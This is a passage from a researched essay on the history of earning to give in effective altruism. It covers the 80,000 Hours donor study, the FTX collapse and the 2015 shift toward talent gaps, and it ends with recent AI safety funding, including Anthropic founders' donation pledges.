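donors. Wiblin's reply is sound on where the money can go, but it doesn't address Mills's point about the donor's own interests, which is close to what Brooks said about daily work.

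### What the donors gave

In 2014, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people pursuing earning to give actually give?* estimated that at least 100 people in effective altruism were earning to give, or 5 to 10% of the movement's active members. The estimate included anyone who aimed to have a high-earning career and give away more than 10% of their income, so a student with those plans could qualify. 80,000 Hours had changed the career plans of 39 of these people. It picked ten of the 39 at random and asked how much they had given over the past three years and expected to give over the next three.

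| Donor | Given over past three years | Expected over next three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | £8,700 |
| 2 | £252 | £360 |
| 3 | £950 | £1,000 |
| 4 | £169 | £625 |
| 5 | £7,500 | £31,250 |
| 6 | £1,000 | £2,500 |
| 7 | £40,625 | £62,500 |
| 8 | £1,620 | £3,240 |
| 9 | £5,750 | £36,875 |
| 10 | £196,875 | £937,500 |
| Total | £254,741 | £1,084,550 |
| Median | £1,310 | £5,970 |

Donor 10, who worked for a trading firm and stayed anonymous, gave 77% of the total. He and donor 7 together gave 93%, and the other eight averaged about £700 a year each. Two of the ten were still students and another had only just started work, which explains some of the small donations. The organisation thought that about four of the 39 had long-term earning prospects like donor 10's. Whether earning to give raised much money therefore depended on a handful of people continuing to give.

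The forecasts are hard to use. 80,000 Hours thought that the 39 would give about £2 million over the next three years, with an 80% chance of between £500,000 and £4 million. Matt Gibb, a start-up founder who was not in the random sample, put his expected donations at £100,000 but thought he would most likely give almost nothing, because his giving depended on his company succeeding. But he and his co-founders had roughly followed MacAskill's advice about deeds by making a legally binding agreement to donate 33% of the proceeds if they sold the company.

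These figures cannot show whether Brooks was right about corruption. He was describing a change that takes years, and many of these people had barely begun their careers. 80,000 Hours selected people who were still pursuing earning to give, so the 39 did not include anyone who had already given it up. Their giving was also self-reported, and they had donated about £100,000 to 80,000 Hours, which collected the reports. 80,000 Hours worried that they might be overconfident, or might exaggerate to please it, and said there was some chance that lots of them would quit. It planned to follow them over time, as a real test would require. Even then, people might quit for reasons other than corruption. Donor 9, for example, was thinking of retiring early to work for effective altruist organisations.

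### Sam Bankman-Fried

The appendix to the study also describes Sam Bankman-Fried, a final-year physics student at MIT who was not part of the random sample. He had been considering politics, journalism and academia until discussions with 80,000 Hours staff made him more interested in earning to give. He had not yet donated anything and planned to join a trading firm. He intended to give away everything he didn't need to live on, which he thought might come to about $1 million a year after three years if he didn't burn out.

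Bankman-Fried went on to co-found FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Fortune (2022) put his peak wealth at $26.5 billion. MacAskill contacted him in 2021 to check that he still meant to donate. In June 2022, Bankman-Fried publicly signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. He therefore had a public commitment and altruistic friends, two of the safeguards that 80,000 Hours had recommended in its reply to Brooks.

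FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy the next year, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 and wrote that he had spent customers' money on "real estate, political contributions, and investments" (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

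80,000 Hours admitted in *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) that it had celebrated Bankman-Fried and written about encouraging him to earn to give, and it began removing him from its site as a positive example. 80,000 Hours (2023) listed the changes it had since made to its advice. In its article on earning to give, it now used him as a negative example, discussed the risks of harm and corruption at more length, and was more sceptical of highly ambitious earning to give, without ruling it out. It also toned down its language about maximising, put more weight on character, and started to vet its case studies more carefully.

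Dorf on Law's *(Re-)Assessing Effective Altruism and Earning to Give After Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) argued that the charges against Bankman-Fried cast no doubt on choosing charities carefully, but the case might cast doubt on earning to give. It is hard to say how much. Bankman-Fried is famous because of the fraud, so his case is weak evidence of how often people who earn to give do serious harm. Most of them never control billions of dollars of other people's money, and people with no charitable plans commit fraud too.

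It is also unclear what went wrong with Sam Bankman-Fried. He may have lost his ideals, as Brooks would have predicted, or never have held them very firmly. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that his willingness to embrace "naive maximising" contributed to the decisions that led to FTX's collapse. If so, he is more like Brooks's detached god than the donor who slowly forgets about malaria, and reminding him of his altruistic aims would not have helped.

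A single case can matter if the harm is large enough. 80,000 Hours expected in 2014 that everyone earning to give would soon be donating a little over £1 million a year in total. At that rate, matching the money lost at FTX would take thousands of years. Recommending that people try to get extremely rich means accepting a small chance of very large harm along with the small chance of very large donations.

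### Whether people kept giving

The best later figures come from Giving What We Can and cover everyone who took its 10% pledge, whatever they earned. Its evaluation for 2023 and 2024, posted on the EA Forum, found that only about 30% of pledgers were recording donations five years after they started. Those who continued gave steady amounts, so average giving fell mainly because people dropped out. The previous evaluation, which had less data and used a different method, had found that average giving stayed stable or rose. Pledgers don't have to record their donations, and some of the other 70% are surely still giving. But when Giving What We Can surveyed people who had stopped recording, it found little sign that most of them were still giving.

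This fits Brooks's prediction that commitments fade, but it doesn't show that high-paid work makes them fade faster. The *EA Survey 2018 Series* found that people earning more than $100,000 were far more likely to keep the pledge than people earning less than $30,000. That is some evidence against the idea that high earnings weaken commitment, but 10% is easier to spare on a high income, and people who had lost interest in effective altruism were probably less likely to fill in the survey. The survey also doesn't distinguish people who took a job in order to donate from those who would have taken it anyway.

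Kaufman, one of the donors in Matthews's article, charted the earlier dropout figures in *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* (2023) and considered recorded donations a decent proxy for actual giving. By then he had left Google for pandemic work and was donating much less.

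## Why 80,000 Hours changed its advice in 2015

In July 2015, 80,000 Hours said that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. It had come to think that the causes it cared about had plenty of money, or soon would, but not enough people who could use it well. Concerns about corruption or harmful jobs had little to do with the change.

### Early doubts

In June 2013, a month after the Washington Post article, GiveWell published *Our take on "earning to give"*. GiveWell welcomed the idea as "one option among many" because the idea made people consider more kinds of job. But it did not want more people to choose careers by "lifetime earnings divided by cost per life saved estimate", which is roughly how Trigg had reasoned. It argued that people's talents differ in a way their dollars do not, so two people who agree about the best causes may rightly do very different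 jobs.

Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, went further in a conference call on careers on 23 January 2014. He said that more money would help, but that GiveWell felt "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor" and couldn't simply buy people who knew how to get things done. (The date comes from Karnofsky (2014), *Conference Call on Altruistic Career Choice*. Todd later dated the call to 2013.) That October, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection* (2014), he said that his favourite causes had too few people partly because they had too little money to create jobs, so the two shortages tended to occur together.

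In May 2015 Ben Kuhn, who was himself earning to give, began to doubt that more people should do the same. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, probably had more money than the rest of the movement would ever give. Kuhn couldn't remember an effective altruist organisation missing a fundraising target. The Gates Foundation had 1,200 employees. At the same ratio of staff to money, Good Ventures would need about 100, and it had about ten. Kuhn suggested that people who were undecided about earning to give should look harder for chances to start charities that large donors would fund.

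Some readers disagreed. One pointed out that organisations set their targets based on what they think they can raise, so meeting a target proves little. Others said that new projects struggled to find a first donor and that the movement's Swiss groups were short of money.

### The July 2015 poll

MacAskill recommended Kuhn's post when he announced the new position in 80,000 Hours' *only a small proportion of people should earn to give long term*. He had asked the team to think of altruistic graduates of good universities who would consider any kind of career, and to say what share of them should make earning to give their long-term plan, "at this point in time, and on the margin". MacAskill and Roman Duda answered 15%, Todd 20% and Wiblin 10%. "On the margin" means the question was about people still choosing a career, given what everyone else was already doing. The answers were only four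 colleagues' guesses, and MacAskill called the exercise a straw poll.

He thought most of the others should go into politics, policy, research or entrepreneurship, or work for organisations that do a lot of good directly. He still often recommended well-paid jobs such as consulting for the first few years, because they build career capital and let people donate in the meantime.

Most of his reasons were about money. Effective altruist organisations generally said they lacked talent more than money. Some donors could already pay several people's salaries and would earn more as their careers progressed. Good Ventures planned to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years and would need people to help. Good ideas also seemed to attract funding. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, had grown to $7 million a year in transfers, and AI safety had gained major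 donors within a couple of years.

MacAskill also argued that many people want to do good only in ways that suit a career they already enjoy. These people can earn to give, so someone willing to do any job should probably choose something fewer people will do. This is a good reason even if money is short. His "boring mathematical reason", that earning to give was unlikely ever to be best for most people because there are many more other paths, is weaker. The number of paths does not determine how many people should take each one.

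In the post, MacAskill acknowledged that the team had once thought "at least a large proportion of people" ought to make earning to give their long-term plan. In its 2013 preface to Sinick's critique, 80,000 Hours had denied ever calling the path typically the best. Both statements can be true, since a large proportion may be less than half, and the denial was about what the group had published. But 80,000 Hours was very keen on earning to give in 2013, and readers would not have learned that from the denial.

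On 12 July, after a discussion on Facebook, MacAskill explained what he had meant by calling the early emphasis a marketing strategy. 80,000 Hours had often illustrated its advice by comparing earning to give with charity work, and it had not pushed back when journalists wanted to write about little else. He said nobody had set out to mislead people, but he regretted not realizing how well the idea would stick. He also thought that people outside effective altruism still considered earning to give far too rarely.

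### What counts as a shortage of talent

Todd argued for the change most fully that November, in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. He called a cause talent-constrained if adding a paid worker with a particular skill would bring "much more progress" than adding that worker's salary in cash. He suggested testing this by asking leaders how much funding they would give up for a good hire.

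This definition does not quite settle which career to choose, because a donor may be able to give much more than the charity job pays. Sophie, the graduate in MacAskill's paper, could work for a charity for $50,000 a year or donate $100,000. If the charity values her work at $90,000, it is short of talent by Todd's definition, but it would still rather have her donation. 80,000 Hours later mentioned a more useful definition in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*: an organisation is talent-constrained if people who could take an important job there would typically contribute more to it by doing so than by earning to give.

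Some of Todd's evidence meets this higher standard. 80,000 Hours had tried the test on four biomedical professors, asking how much yearly funding they would give up to gain an "especially good researcher". The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two professors put the figure in the millions. Few people could donate that much, but the figures apply only to especially good researchers, which few graduates can count on becoming. Most organisations building the effective altruism community also told Todd they struggled more with hiring than with fundraising, and many would turn down major funding to get the right person.

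Todd argued that anyone who could set up another international development charity good enough for GiveWell to recommend would have access to tens of millions of dollars. Large donors such as the Gates Foundation would also pay competent people to expand a proven programme. He thought the movement had neglected foreign policy, government and climate policy because it had started by asking where to give money. For example, a diplomat might slightly improve relations between America and China, which a donor can't easily do with money.

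Todd made an exception for factory farming. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators told him that vegan advocacy groups had lots of keen volunteers but not enough money to hire them. Cash transfers were another exception, because GiveDirectly could use enormous sums. Todd addressed his post only to people who thought they could do much more good than cash transfers. MacAskill had also said that people who rated transfers among the best options would want more donors.

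Todd expected the shortage of people to get worse as funding grew. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in a couple of years, as students started work and junior traders got promoted. Good Ventures might eventually give away $8 billion through Open Philanthropy, a project it ran with GiveWell to find the best causes to fund. At a 5% return, that sum would earn $400 million a year, and spending the principal over 40 years would add another $200 million a year. Open Philanthropy was then giving tens of millions a year, but by 2017 it was giving $200 million to $300 million.

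### AI safety in 2015

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation in Boston, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute offered about $6 million of it in a first round and received nearly 300 applications. On 1 July it announced 37 winning teams, who would share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. It said it would keep Musk's other $4 million for whichever areas looked most promising (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The projects included teaching AI systems human preferences and keeping weapons under human control.

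Todd took this as evidence that money was no longer the main problem. Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, he wrote, because that was all it took to fund the remaining good proposals. Research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had also won large academic grants and might not find enough talented researchers to fill the posts. Todd knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but thought there were too few people to do it. He conceded that some funders worried instead that the research might not be able to make progress at all.

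Open Philanthropy's own account is a little different. It gave $1,186,000 because the good proposals would have cost more than the money available. Musk had capped his contribution to the round, and the institute had to spend it evenly over three years, which made shorter projects hard to fund. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), about eight of the 37 winners would probably have missed out without the extra grant. But $1.2 million was enough to fund every proposal that the reviewers rated among the strongest, which suggests that there were not many more good proposals to fund.

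The researchers could probably have used more money than they asked for. The institute told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Many winning projects cost about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect to pay for one graduate student. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected the small budgets were part of the reason. Todd's figure of $1 million therefore understates how much the field could have spent.

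Todd thought that paying researchers more would not do much to fix the shortage, because the skills take many years to learn and few people were interested in the work. In a footnote he added that funders can't easily tell whether someone is making progress on such vague problems, so if they hire a computer scientist who does not care about the risks, they may pay for research that does little to reduce them. Open Philanthropy's review gives some support to this. After watching the projects for a year and a half, Open Philanthropy had become more worried that researchers would describe their existing work as AI safety without changing it.

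Higher pay also costs more than it seems to. Suppose an organisation has ten employees on equal pay and has to offer 10% more to attract an eleventh. It gives everyone the same raise out of fairness. The ten raises cost one full salary and the new employee costs 1.1, so the organisation pays 2.1 salaries for one extra person. That may still be worthwhile for an exceptional researcher. Donors can also pay to train people, as one of Kuhn's readers had suggested, but training takes time.

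### Hurford's case for 50 to 80%

In August 2015, between MacAskill's post and Todd's, Peter Hurford argued that closer to 50% of the movement as a whole should earn to give, and perhaps as much as 80%. He had been trying to raise money for effective altruist projects, and people kept telling him they were surprised that nobody had already funded the projects.

His main example was the Against Malaria Foundation. It had two full-time staff and, by GiveWell's estimate, could use about $5 million more that year, so each employee created an opening for $2.5 million in donations. In one survey, people earning to give donated an average of $9,500 a year. It would take 263 of them to fill the gap that one employee created, which implies that 99.6% of people should earn to give. At the other extreme, GiveDirectly could use as little as $40,000 per employee, and optimistic donors expected to give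 $56,000 a year within three years. With those figures about 42% should earn to give. (Hurford calculated 29%, apparently by mistake.)

Hurford did not expect most new workers to create funding openings as large as the Against Malaria Foundation's, so he also considered a movement whose donors only had to cover salaries and overheads of about $50,000 per worker. If 15% of people earned to give and supported the other 85%, each donor would have to give about $283,000 a year. If donors gave $50,000 each, which was more than they were giving then, the movement would need one donor for every worker.

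This calculation is weak because people earning to give do not have to pay for everyone else. Good Ventures could pay many of the salaries, and governments, universities and companies would pay most of the people MacAskill wanted in policy, research and business. One reader who allowed for this arrived at 25 to 50%. Hurford was also estimating a share for the existing movement, many of whose members could not choose freely among jobs, whereas MacAskill had asked only about graduates who could.

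Todd replied that GiveWell had chosen the Against Malaria Foundation because it needed money and few staff, and that someone who started from GiveWell or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would conclude that most people should do direct work. He was right that one charity cannot show what a whole movement needs, but a donor needs only one good charity that can use the money. If the Against Malaria Foundation can use millions more, earning to give remains valuable however many other organisations are short of staff. Direct work is better only if it does more good than the bednets a person could have paid for, which depends on how much more important they think AI safety or foreign policy is than malaria.

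### Money and people since 2015

By 2016 MacAskill was worried that the movement would overcorrect. He still thought that about 15% of people should earn to give in the long term, but only 10% of those at that year's main effective altruism conference planned to. Organisations there said their shortage of people was only slightly worse than their shortage of money. He added that large funders miss small projects, may change their priorities, and often don't want to provide an organisation's whole budget. MacAskill disclosed that he ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, which depended heavily on donations from people earning to give.

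He also warned that the people who earn the most are not always the ones who should earn to give. Suppose that each year Jane could either donate $100,000 or write eight research papers, and Joe could either donate $50,000 or write three papers of the same quality. Jane is better at both, but raising $100,000 means giving up eight papers if Jane earns it and only six if Joe does. Joe should therefore earn the money and Jane should do the research.

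Some people also misread the phrase "talent gap" to mean that any talented person could easily get a job in effective altruism. In November 2018, 80,000 Hours explained that causes are short of specific skills, such as research experience in machine learning combined with an understanding of AI safety. Such shortages make it hard for most people to get hired, and a typical hiring process accepts only 1 to 10% of applicants. 80,000 Hours still recommended earning to give to people whose skills did not match. In April 2019, it added a warning to Todd's 2015 post.

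In 2021 Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, up from roughly $10 billion in 2015, and were giving away about 1% of it a year. The number of people had grown more slowly, to about 7,400 active members. He said he would usually rather have one more person well suited to running large projects or choosing grants than another donor giving $3 million a year. But more than a third of the $46 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, and that share disappeared in 2022. People who had changed careers because of the available money then had to compete for much less of it.

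80,000 Hours now says that earning to give is not typically the best way to have an impact but is worth considering for many people. It suggests that people ask a good organisation whether it would rather have their work or, say, $30,000 a year. The case for earning to give is strongest for people who are well suited to a high-paying job, are very unsure which problem matters most, or want to help a cause that is short of money.

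In AI safety, the shortage now includes people who can decide where the money should go. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, increased its technical AI safety grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025 as its team tripled in size. It thought each dollar did about as much good as before, so good projects had evidently been waiting for someone to assess them. In late 2025 the team still had only three grant investigators.

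Far more money may be coming from the AI company Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped review the 2015 proposals as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky works at Anthropic too. When the company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, its seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees also plan to give, and the company will add up to three times what they donate, but most of them can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledge is "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), its value depends on the share price, and it covers any cause, not just AI safety. Many of these people probably joined Anthropic for the work rather than to have more to give away, in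 which case they are not earning to give in the usual sense.

In some areas, money from Anthropic can't easily replace other donations. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives to stay impartial, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Groups that want to stop or slow AI development may also get little of this money, since donors who own shares in an AI company have a financial reason to prefer other kinds of safety work. Coefficient Giving called for more AI safety funders in October 2025, partly to correct its own blind spots. Jeff Kaufman suggested that donors give sooner, because their money will matter less once the Anthropic donations arrive.
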